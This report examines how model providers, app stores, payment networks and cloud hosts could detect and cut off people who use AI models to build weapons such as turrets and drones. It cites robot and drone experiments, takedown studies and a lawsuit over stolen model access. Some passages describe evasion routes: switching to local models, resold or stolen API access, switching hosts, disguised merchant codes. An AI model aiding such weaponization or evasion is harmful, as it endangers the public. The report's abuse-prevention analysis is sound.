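| Time for five tasks, including one that only the team with Claude completed | Not all completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Code written | 1,136 lines | 10,309 lines | 1,045 lines |
| Robot fetched the ball on its own | No | No | No |

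Claude assisted the 2025 teams, but less than a year later it did the same work itself in minutes. At that speed, a human reviewer will usually reach a case too late, so only a refusal or an automatic block could keep the code from the user. A weapon would take longer than a robot dog that arrives ready to walk, because someone still has to build the mount and get it to aim accurately. Claude did worst at precise control. It could get the robot behind the ball but couldn't steer the ball to its target.

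The 2025 figures are limited evidence because they come from only two teams on one day, and the participants were used to working with Claude daily. Anthropic expects that people less familiar with AI would show a smaller difference. That may be less true of the later result, since someone who only has to plug in a laptop and approve commands needs little skill.

### Drones and weapons

Following a person with a drone is closer to embodied misuse than fetching a ball is, although search and rescue teams need the same ability. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, 15 models wrote software for a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, split the job into five parts and simulated each one. To set a standard, its staff had first solved every part with the help of coding agents.

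The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that standard on four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs, and on three on average. It failed to build an accurate map of the office from video. On a real drone, it followed the person more closely than Andon's own software did, but it couldn't fly between rooms and once mistook a wall for a doorway. The drone flew slowly inside a single office. Anthropic and Andon Labs accept that this is far from a test of operational use, but they expect the whole task to become feasible soon after a model can build the map.

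Experiments that involve weapons directly are rare. One exception is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which covers tasks such as engineering drones to strike a moving target. The company found that, for some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only a small number of highly trained experts could do before. This is much stronger evidence of dangerous uplift than an experiment with a robot dog can provide. Anthropic uses the results to argue for safeguards on its own service, such as its new classifier.

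### A common interface for devices

The team without Claude took until after lunch to connect to the robot. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is meant to remove that kind of obstacle. On 27 August 2026, the company opened a preview to research laboratories and advanced manufacturers, which must apply for access. The standard gives each device a driver, software that offers simple commands such as reading or setting a temperature. The owner describes the device in ordinary language, and the driver turns the description into a file that lists what the device can measure, what a model may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Anthropic reports that this cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

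The first users' results are encouraging but come from specialist laboratories. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster than before. At QuEra, which makes quantum computers, a model wrote a controller that restored a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. The biotechnology company Genentech had more mixed results. Claude attributed errors to faulty software, and researchers had to explain that foam in the samples was causing them.

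The driver's safety limits should catch some of a model's mistakes. They offer less protection against a malicious owner, because the owner supplies the description of the device. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no details of how the standard will verify a model's identity, restrict its permissions or log its commands. A log would help investigators after an attack, provided the owner had not deleted it.

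For now, the application process keeps home builders out. But Anthropic plans to release the standard as open source, and Raspberry Pi, whose small, cheap computers are popular with hobbyists, is already adding support to several products. The standard also works with any company's models, so someone who sets up a device with Claude and then loses the account could connect another model to the same driver. They wouldn't have to repeat the work that took the team without Claude all morning.

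## App stores: review before release and removal afterwards

Apple and Google inspect an app before the public can download it from their stores, but a language model's provider never sees an API customer's program. If the provider could examine a turret's control software before anyone used the turret, it would rely less on guessing the software's purpose from API requests. The app stores' record gives some idea of what such an inspection would catch and how much it would burden people with lawful projects.

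### From enrolment to appeal

The stores check developers first. Apple says it rejected more than 138,000 fraudulent developer enrolments in 2025 (*The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*, 2026). Google verifies developers so that a real person or company is accountable for each app, which makes it harder for banned developers to return anonymously.

The developer then submits the app. Apple's software searches it for malicious patterns, compares it with other apps and flags suspicious changes in updates, so that human reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful cases. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and also combines AI with human review.

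A reviewer can also ask the developer what the app is for. In early 2025 Joshua Aaron submitted ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. Apple rejected it at first, then questioned him in messages and several video calls, some with its lawyers. Apple approved the app in April after about five weeks, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which Aaron's lawyers filed in his suit against the government. Few apps can get that much attention, but a provider that sells API access normally has no such conversation with a customer.

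Both companies keep checking apps after release. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as, for example, puzzles or calculators before their developers changed them to commit financial fraud. According to Google's help pages, when Google rejects an update, the previous version stays in the store and the developer's account standing is unaffected, whereas a removal takes down every version. Either company can close a developer's account for serious abuse.

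Developers can appeal, and Google (2025) introduced a 180-day window for contesting a closed account. Appeals to Apple rarely succeed. In 2025, Apple restored 423 apps after 26,305 appeals and 499 developer accounts after 10,127 appeals. Apple says this is because most of these cases involved fraud or illegality.

### What the yearly figures count

The totals for 2025 come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and, for Google, from its own blog and from Surfshark's *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026), in which the VPN company summarises Google's transparency report:

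| 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions rejected | 23% (2.1 million of 9.1 million) | 8% |
| Apps removed after publication | 166,899 | More than 2 million |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | About 126,000 |
| Developer accounts restored | 499 | More than 12,500 |

Google's blog also gives narrower counts. Google kept 1.75 million apps out of the store for breaking its policies and banned more than 80,000 accounts for trying to publish harmful apps. The account figure is well below the 126,000 in the table, probably because Google also closes accounts for other reasons.

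Very few of these decisions concerned physical danger. Apple counts submissions rather than apps, so an app that fails three times adds three rejections. It later approved about 387,000 submissions that it had first rejected. About 65% of the rejections cited rules on performance, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, and only 7% cited safety rules. Of the removals, 54% were for fraud and 43% were of outdated apps. All but 333 of the developer account closures were for fraud. As with Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts, the total mostly reflects action against fraud, so a provider that copied the stores' methods could not expect to catch as many weapon builders.

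### What review misses

Apps that undress people in photographs are a good test of app review, because Apple and Google both ban them from their stores and anyone can check whether an app can do this. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reported that people had downloaded them more than 700 million times and that the apps had earned over $117 million. Apple had listed some as suitable for children as young as four.

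AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026) reports that Apple removed 28 of the nudify apps after the watchdog and CNBC contacted it. Less than three months later, Apple's and Google's stores were still approving some such apps. Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026), from April, adds that the stores' advertising and search suggestions sometimes led users to them.

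It is unclear how many of the apps found in April had been removed earlier and come back under new names. Apple's transparency report includes the number of apps restored on appeal, but not the number that return under a different name. But 59,000 apps changed after approval, so an app's passing review once is a weak guarantee of what it will do later.

Forty-seven apps are a tiny fraction of the 2.2 million in Apple's store, and review may well have stopped many more. But an image editor can look harmless until a reviewer asks it to undress someone, and reviewers missed these apps even though they could have run that test. Programs that control machines are harder still to judge, because running one that turns a motor on a test bench would show only a motor turning.

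### ICEBlock and the pressure to remove lawful apps

ICEBlock had more than a million users when Apple removed it on 2 October 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News the same day, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple told Aaron that the app broke a rule against defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content. Citing information from law enforcement, it said the locations of officers "can be used to harm such officers individually or as a group". Aaron replied that he had not changed the app's content or features since Apple vetted it.

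The argument for removal is that ICEBlock endangered agents. Bondi said the app put them at risk "just for doing their jobs" (Fortune, 2025). A week before the removal, a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. Apple later cited concerns about agents' safety after that shooting, including concerns raised by the administration (Sellers, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) reminded Apple in a letter that the right to free speech is not absolute.

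Aaron's side compares ICEBlock to the speed-trap warnings in Apple Maps and Waze, which Apple allows. His lawyers add that users could not post photographs or videos, and that officials have cited no evidence that the app played a part in the Dallas attack. They also point out that Apple's rule covers content *likely* to harm a targeted group, while Apple based its notice to Aaron on information that *can* be used for harm, which is a much lower standard. In a letter to Apple, Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, defended the developers as people using their skills to help communities look out for one another.

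The court dispute is about why Apple acted. The government argues in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that Apple had its own reasons to moderate its store and that Aaron has not shown that anyone threatened the company. By mid-November 2026, the judge had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

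A similar case, about a Facebook group and an app called Eyes Up that archives ICE activity, went against the government. In April 2026 a judge in Illinois found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removal of both and hinting at prosecution (Gibson and Hefter, *Rosado v. Bondi*, 2026). The government settled in November and agreed to stop pressing Apple and Meta, which made the judge's order permanent (The Indianapolis Focal, *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app*, 2026). This helps Aaron, but it does not settle what Bondi's department told Apple about ICEBlock. Even if he wins, the orders he seeks would bind the government, and Apple could still decline to carry the app.

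Whatever the court decides, Apple removed ICEBlock, which it had approved after a five-week review, on the day the government contacted it, under a rule broad enough to cover almost anything unpleasant. OpenAI's undefined ban on "weapons" would be just as easy to stretch, for instance to cover an app that teaches lawful gun maintenance. Outsiders might not learn that a government had requested the ban. Apple's transparency report lists 39 apps taken down in the United States on government demand in 2025, all from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ICEBlock is not among them, presumably because Apple recorded it as a breach of its own guidelines. If providers start publishing figures on weapons bans, they should count separately those that followed a government request, whatever rule they cited.

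The takedown also left ICEBlock on the phones of people who already had it, though they couldn't download it again. A provider's ban is stronger in this respect, because a program that needs a hosted model for each command stops working at once.

### Could a provider review robot programs?

OpenAI did something similar until November 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It did not give a reason in its changelog. The most likely reason is that reviewing every application was slow for customers and expensive for OpenAI, even though most customers were building low-risk tools such as writing aids.

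That reason is less convincing for programs that move machines, because there are far fewer of them and software can now do much of the reading. Apple says a combination of AI and human reviewers has helped it keep up with a surge in submissions driven by AI coding tools. The hypothetical provider in the section on detection has 100,000 accounts whose programs seem to control motors. Spending an hour on each would take about sixty full-time reviewers a year. A large company could afford that, and the provider would need fewer reviewers if it exempted toys and household devices.

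Deciding what to review is harder. Hobbyists may change their code several times a day, so a provider can't realistically inspect every version. It could instead approve a description of the machine, along with the system instructions and the list of commands that the program sends with its requests. If the list later changed, the provider could pause access and ask why. This would catch some of the bait-and-switch that troubles Apple, without the provider holding the customer's code. It would not catch a change of hardware, such as replacing a camera with a rifle, because the same pan and tilt commands work for both.

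Reviewers could therefore ask for a photograph or short video of the machine. Anthropic already requires an operator, a safe stop and independent limits for hardware that could injure people, so it could use a registration form to ask customers to show how they meet those conditions. A person planning an attack could lie on the form, but lying takes some preparation, and the provider would have a clear reason to close the account if it discovered the lie.

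Registration would probably work best against people like the engineer with the sentry rifle, who worked on it openly. He would have had to describe the rifle or invent a cover story before giving it a spoken command, and OpenAI could have refused him before he filmed anything. Registration would not affect people who only ask a model for help with code or design, because they have no program to register. It could also make some users harder to monitor, because a hobbyist with a harmless robot who finds the form tiresome may switch to a model on their own machine, where no provider sees the requests.

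Registration seems worth trying only for machines that could seriously injure someone. A provider could start with a trial and publish how many applicants it refused, how many it later caught using a different machine from the one they registered, and how long honest customers waited for approval.

### Programs from outside the store

People can also avoid store review by installing software from elsewhere. In one month of 2026, Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and the alternative marketplaces it approves. Android is more open. In 2025, Google's built-in scanner, Play Protect, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play and either warned users or blocked the apps.

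These defences protect a phone's owner from other people's software. Google's scanner, for example, blocks apps downloaded through browsers and messaging services if they request sensitive permissions that may be used for financial fraud. A store's main power is to keep an app from reaching strangers, which does not hinder someone writing a control program for their own turret. That person is both developer and user, wants the program to run, and needs only one copy.

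Google is extending developer verification from its store to the wider Android system, but it has added a type of account that lets students and hobbyists distribute apps to a limited number of devices without full verification. This is a sensible concession to people learning to program, but it also largely meets the needs of someone building a weapon at home. Many builders would not use a phone anyway. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, both teams worked from laptops, on which people can run a program they have just written without going through a store.

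## Payment networks: cutting off the seller's money

Someone who runs their own control program on a laptop doesn't need an app store, but still has to buy motors, a camera and access to a model, usually by card. Card companies can badly damage a business by refusing to process its customers' payments. They have done this with some success to sellers of unlicensed medicines and pirated software, because those sellers needed money from thousands of strangers, but a person building one turret for their own use doesn't need anyone to pay them.

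### Who does what in a card payment

When a customer pays online, the seller sends the card details and the price to its own bank. That bank asks the customer's bank for approval through a card network. If the customer's bank agrees, it sets the money aside and typically transfers it about a day later. Each company involved has some power over the seller:

| Company | Role | Power over a seller |
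|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank | Issues the card and approves each payment | Can decline payments to certain banks or types of business |
| Card network, such as Visa or Mastercard | Connects the banks and sets the rules | Can fine the seller's bank or exclude it |
| Seller's bank | Provides the account that receives card payments | Can refuse the seller, hold back money or close the account |
| Payment processor, such as Stripe | Handles the transactions and often signs up sellers | Can refuse or drop the seller |

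The seller's bank has the most reason to be careful, because it has to refund customers who dispute their payments months later if the seller has vanished (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012). Banks therefore assess new sellers for the risk of fraud, disputes and fines, and many refuse whole trades, such as online pharmacies and pornography. Firms that accept risky sellers may charge 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop can pay under 2%. These firms also commonly hold back a tenth of the seller's revenue for three to six months.

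Each seller's account has a four-digit code for its line of business, such as 5912 for pharmacies. The customer's bank sees this code, the amount and the country of the seller's bank when it decides whether to approve a payment. If a seller breaks the network's rules, the network fines the seller's bank, and the fines rise with repeated violations. The seller's bank can recover the fines from the money it kept back. If it drops the seller, it can also add the seller to MATCH, Mastercard's list of terminated merchants. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with an interest in promoting alternatives to cards, a listed seller has little chance of getting a standard account elsewhere.

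### The banks behind spam

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) followed the trade behind spam email from the message to the delivered goods. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links over three months and identified 45 sales programmes, businesses that run online shops and pay commission to the spammers who advertise them. They then tried to place 120 orders. The customer's bank authorised 76 of these, which went to only 13 sellers' banks. Three of those banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods, measured by the volume of spam.

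Spammers could replace a blocked web address within minutes for about a dollar. A new merchant account was much harder to get, and the researchers found no provider willing to set one up in under five days. They kept placing orders for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks, but only one of the banks they moved to was new to the study.

McCoy and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, then checked what happened when accounts closed. Over about two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes that sold medicines or counterfeit software. During that time, brand owners began reporting individual accounts to the card networks, and the researchers obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the reported account went out of use within 30 days. The next order from the same programme shows how well the seller recovered:

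| Next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, medicines (32 accounts) | Complaint, software (16 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through at another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Most complaints forced the seller to change banks without putting it out of business. Among medicine sellers, accounts with complaints were no more likely than other closed accounts to be the seller's last. Software sellers stopped about twice as often, although that figure is based on six accounts. Some failed orders may also have made complaints look more effective than they were, because sellers had started to recognise and refuse investigators' test purchases.

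Persistence probably explains the difference. One large manufacturer targeted all the software programmes and reported each new account they opened, so a bank that took them on could expect trouble within weeks. Several programmes closed, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in counterfeit software. The complaints about medicines were less consistent, and that market was larger and more profitable.

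Sellers who survived could lose more than $1 million held back by their old bank when they moved to a new one. Some pharmacies began asking new customers for photo ID to screen out investigators, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed. Many sellers also disguised their business. Nearly 90% of medicine payments carried the correct category code at the start of the study, but only about 30% did in its last two months. McCoy's later talk *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* described rogue processors that share blacklists of suspected investigators.

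Complaints had this much effect because few banks would take such sellers and a replacement took time to arrange. The banks' contracts also required them to follow the networks' rules, so a complaint made in the United States could affect a bank in Azerbaijan without going through a local court. Levchenko and colleagues doubted that the sales were illegal in some of the countries where the banks operated. But the pressure also relied on the sellers' desire for profit. Spammers give up when selling becomes unprofitable, whereas someone who wants to hurt people has no sales to lose.

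### Civitai, Steam and itch.io

More recent disputes have involved lawful material. Civitai is a website where people share image-generating AI models and pay to run them. Civitai (2025) says payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose card payments. The site tightened some of its rules but kept the content, and its processor left on 22 May. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) blames payment companies for treating AI sites as high-risk even when their adult content is legal and moderated. The processors had a better reason than that suggests. According to *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, 404 Media had repeatedly shown people using the site to make sexual images of others without their consent.

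The number of people buying Civitai's credits fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Losing card payments was probably the main cause, though the new content rules may have driven some customers away. In October Civitai got card payments back through Stripe, but only for a separate site without sexual content. The original site kept that content and took other forms of payment.

Pressure from payment processors did contribute to a more targeted change. Civitai cited the processors and new laws when it banned models that imitate real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The ban removed an important source of non-consensual images, at least for a time, but it could not remove copies of the models that users had already downloaded.

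In July 2025 the campaign group Collective Shout complained to payment processors about *No Mercy* and other adult games on Steam and itch.io, two online game shops. Steam removed some games and told developers to comply with the standards of its processors and their banks. The smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search, more than 20,000 by Notebookcheck's count.

Itch.io's *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains why the site went further than Steam. Steam approves each game before publication, so it could identify the ones that worried the payment processors. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than two million pages and could not rely on users to label their content accurately. It also depended on Stripe and PayPal to collect money for all its creators and was too small to resist their demands. According to Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content*,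 the site later restored free adult games first, on condition that their creators switched off payments.

It is hard to tell who made the decision, because Mastercard and Valve, which owns Steam, give different accounts. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denies having evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and says it allows "all lawful purchases". In GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), Valve says that Mastercard dealt with the processors and their banks, and that the processors then rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

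Both accounts could be accurate. A network that fines banks for breaking a broad rule does not need to judge any particular game, because the banks and processors have good reason to be cautious. The shop then has nobody to argue with. The digital rights group EFF had earlier objected that processors were blocking some lawful sales without the backing of any law or court judgment.

A company that resells access to a language model is in much the same position as itch.io. It may have thousands of customers and know little about what each of them is building. If its payment processor objected to weapon projects, the reseller would probably block anything that looked like a gun or a turret, including games and camera mounts, because one missed project could cost it all its revenue.

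### Gun sellers and the merchant code

Payment companies have also restricted lawful gun sales. According to *Firearms Sellers Say They're Being Choked Off From Payment Processors* (Bolar, 2015), in 2015 PayPal, Square and Stripe barred sales of guns, ammunition and some accessories. Dealers objected that they already faced stricter regulation than most businesses.

Stripe has since eased its rule by moving firearms from its list of prohibited businesses to its restricted list, so a seller can apply but has to satisfy Stripe's risk team. The restricted list also covers regulated gun parts, such as suppressors, according to *More Positive News Stripe Updates Policies to Reverse Firearm Industry Discrimination*, from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF. A motorised mount sold without a gun may not count as a regulated part.

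The US government has been pushing in the same direction. An executive order of August 2025 told financial institutions not to refuse customers over their politics, religion or "lawful industry involvement", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Sends Debanking Letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026). In March 2026 the chairman of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard to remind them of their obligations. The letter to Stripe cites a press report that the company had dropped a family business for selling gun accessories. In October the regulator of the largest US banks accused some of them of letting political concerns affect whom they served, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political ‘Debanking’* (2026). An American processor would now hesitate to drop a lawful seller of motorised gun mounts.

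The category code for gun shops has been just as contentious. These shops used to share broader codes with other retailers. In August 2022, New York City's pension funds urged Mastercard and American Express to create a separate code to help track gun sales, Fortune reported. In the year to March 2024, legislators in 19 states proposed or passed laws for or against its use.

Supporters of a merchant category code for gun shops hope banks could use it to spot a sudden run of purchases before a shooting. But the code identifies only the shop, so a bank can't distinguish a rifle from a tent bought there. The code would be even less useful for finding a turret, because the owner may have had the gun for years, and the other parts come from electronics and hobby shops, whose codes don't suggest a weapon.

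### What payments could reveal about a turret

Payments are poor evidence against someone who builds a turret alone. The builder's bank sees a purchase from an electronics shop, another from a camera shop and a few dollars a month to a model provider. Thousands of people who build robots or film birds make similar purchases. The payment for model access looks the same whether the customer wants help with a poem or a gun mount, and the provider already has much better evidence in the customer's requests. A card may help the provider recognise a banned customer who returns, but it is a weak identity check because relatives share cards and many people have several.

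Vendors of ready-made kits are easier to reach. The engineer with the sentry rifle needed no payments from the public while he was a hobbyist, but the company he founded takes pre-orders for its anti-drone turrets. A less scrupulous firm could sell gun-aiming kits to anyone. It would have to advertise, which would make it easy to find, and investigators could identify its bank through a test purchase, as the spam researchers did. If the kit relied on a hosted model, the model's provider could also set up the purchased kit, send it a distinctive command and find the vendor's API account by searching its own records for that command.

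Closing both a vendor's merchant account and its API account would work better than closing only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor sells 50 kits a month and needs three weeks to find another bank. Closing its merchant account would stop or delay about 35 sales, but kits already sold would keep working. Closing its API account as well would disable spoken commands on those kits until the vendor or the owners connected another model.

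A provider might still struggle to get the merchant account closed. The brand owners in the spam cases could show that sellers were infringing their trademarks, and the card networks had a process for such complaints. Even so, two programmes selling pirated software kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other products. A gun-aiming kit may be legal where the vendor sells it, and breaking a provider's usage policy does not obviously breach the card networks' rules. The provider would have a stronger case if the vendor used its name without permission, but the vendor could then change the label.

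Unauthorised resale of model access looks like a better target. A reseller has to collect money from many customers, and it breaks the provider's terms whatever those customers are building. Some of the resale networks Anthropic found also paid with stolen cards. When the cards' owners dispute those payments, the provider learns which accounts were fraudulent, though often only weeks later. Closing a reseller's merchant account could cut off some people whose projects the provider cannot see clearly. It would do little against resellers whose customers pay in cryptocurrency or through other systems outside the card networks. Counterfeit software sellers had little success with such alternatives in 2012, when few shoppers knew how to use them. But Civitai still had nearly half its buyers four months after it lost card payments.

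## Cloud hosts, and how the three kinds of company compare

When Civitai lost its card processor, it found other ways to take money, but it still needed computers to run its models. Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent computers to websites, app developers and anyone who wants to run an open-weight model without buying the hardware. A host can switch off a rented computer, which stops whatever depends on it. But the host often doesn't know what the computer is doing, because it avoids looking at customers' data and relies heavily on complaints.

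### From a complaint to a suspension

Anyone can report abuse to AWS. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, a report of a network attack should give the time, the network addresses of the attacker and the victim, and extracts from the victim's logs. For a fraudulent website, AWS needs the web address and the reasons for suspecting it. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* says AWS traces the customer partly through the network address in use at the time, then sends them the complaint.

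The customer can fix the problem or dispute the complaint. If the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours, AWS may block the rented resources or suspend the account. AWS says that suspensions are rare and that it tries to disable only the resource at fault. This caution makes sense because one account may support a whole business, with thousands of users who did nothing wrong.

Companies also pass complaints to each other. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack traffic, sends abuse reports to the site's owner. If the owner has no working contact for them, Cloudflare sends them to the company that hosts the site, according to its *Customer abuse report obligations*. Hosts may also learn of abuse when they notice a flood of traffic leaving one of their machines, when a cardholder disputes a bill that a thief ran up, or when a court orders them to act.

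All of this works best against offences committed over a network, because the victim's computer records the address to complain about. A person hit by a pellet from a turret has no such record. If a model on a rented computer controls the turret, the host sees one customer exchanging data with one house, much as it would with a security camera.

### Why hosts rarely look inside

Customers keep medical records, trade secrets and private messages on rented computers, and many would leave a host that read them. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company opened a review, but it did not read the unit's stored data.

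In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that in its review the company never opened the customer's files and worked from its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In September Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

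By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. The Guardian's follow-up, excerpted in BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, reported that the move seemed to have happened within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use AWS instead. Microsoft enforced its rule, but the customer had weeks to prepare and, if those sources were right, another large host to go to. A home builder could switch hosts much more easily, because they would need to move only one small model rather than a huge archive.

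### Renting a computer and buying access to a model

Cloud hosts also sell access to ready-made models, and they supervise that business more closely. AWS explains that on Amazon Bedrock, its service offering models from many companies, each model maker's usage policy applies alongside Amazon's rules. A separate AWS policy forbids customers from using its AI services, including other companies' models, to harm individuals or groups. So a customer who uses Claude through Bedrock to direct a gun mount still breaks Anthropic's weapons ban. If the same customer rents only a computer and installs an open-weight model, Anthropic's policy no longer applies, and no model service screens the requests.

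Google's supervision depends on the model. For ordinary models, Google Cloud runs classifiers and may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if the classifiers find something suspicious. It has stricter terms for models it designates "Advanced AI", which include Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and recent versions of Claude Opus. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* says that customers may be unable to opt out of logging for some of these. Google staff can assess flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them.

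Microsoft also usually gives customers of its Azure OpenAI service a chance to explain or stop the abuse before it suspends them, except in severe or repeated cases. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, some customers with sensitive data can apply for an exemption from the usual storage and human review. OpenAI can limit such exemptions on its own API by declaring a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, according to its *Your data*. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs, which staff may not read unless the law requires it. Automated systems could still search these logs for a weapon project, but a reviewer could not check whether a flag was correct.

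Selling one model through several companies can also make bans less effective. If Anthropic bans someone from its own service, the ban fully protects the public only if the cloud hosts that sell Claude also learn of it, and it is unclear how often they do.

### How long takedowns last

The best measurements of what happens after a takedown come from booters, which are websites that sell network attacks. For a few dollars a month, a customer with no technical skill can flood a website or a rival gamer's home connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2018 the police seized the web addresses of 15 large booters. Three days later, one was back among the world's million most visited sites under a new address, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019).

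Police in several countries began a much larger campaign in December 2022. Hosting companies and sellers of web addresses helped to redirect the booters' visitors to a police notice. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, combined records of those visits with millions of records of attacks:

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses seized | 49 | 13 |
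| Booters that returned | More than half | All |
| Median time to return | 1 day | 2 days |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% | Minimal |

Attacks fell for about six weeks at most after a campaign that initially took half of all working booters offline and included arrests in the United States and Britain. Even if the fall had stayed at its full level for all six weeks, it would have prevented only about 2% to 5% of a normal year's attacks.

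The operators' new sites looked much like the old ones but had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business. The police also ran fake booters that warned people who signed up, which made customers less sure whom to trust. The campaign seriously hurt individual sellers, but the market as a whole soon supplied as many attacks as before.

A cheaper measure worked for longer, at least in Britain. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. It probably worked because many customers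 wrongly believe that using a booter is legal. Some people who ask a model to aim an air rifle may also not know that the provider forbids it, and a warning may be enough to stop them.

Companies, rather than the police, put pressure on Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment. Card networks dropped it in 2016 and hundreds of server rental firms banned it between 2014 and 2019, but its activity did not fall. In August 2022 a Canadian trans activist began a public campaign against the forum after a member's false report brought armed police to her home. Cloudflare withdrew its protection 12 days into the campaign. Other protection firms followed within two weeks, and several of the largest internet carriers later refused at times to carry the forum's traffic.

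The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and again in October, but it came back. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found in *No Easy Way Out* that its posts, active users and traffic had fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of the casual users left, compared with half of the core members. The researchers followed the forum only to the end of 2022, so some of those users may have returned later.

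That reduced harassment, but the people who stayed were disproportionately the most committed. Members also needed little skill to return, because the administrator controlled the content and repaired the site for them. Vu and colleagues doubt that court orders against one service provider after another would work much better unless someone also arrests or otherwise stops the people who maintain such a site.

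Someone building a turret alone has to do the administrator's work, so a ban may be more effective against a person with little technical skill. But a lone builder has no visitors to lose, and losing visitors was the main damage to the booters.

### Stolen access and a court order

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for misusing hosted models. The group got into customers' accounts with login details that the customers had accidentally exposed, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things. The models included those in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, according to the company's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

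In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website that the group depended on. After the court papers became public in January, members of the group began blaming one another, some apparently in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement.

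An account ban could not have achieved this. The accounts belonged to Microsoft's own customers, so closing them would have punished the victims and left the resellers free to use other stolen logins. The lawsuit instead reached the group's website and some of its members. Microsoft considers it an effective disruption and a strong deterrent, but has not published how much misuse fell or for how long, which the booter takedowns showed is important to measure.

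A model provider could use the same approach against a business that sells weapon control built on stolen access. It would rarely be worth using against a single hobbyist, who may have broken a contract but no law.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule, based on a 2021 executive order, that would require US companies renting out computing to verify the identities of their foreign customers only (Justia, 2024). Hosts would have to collect details such as a customer's name, address, source of payment and network addresses, according to *Cloud Services Compliance* by Bombach, Brennan and colleagues.

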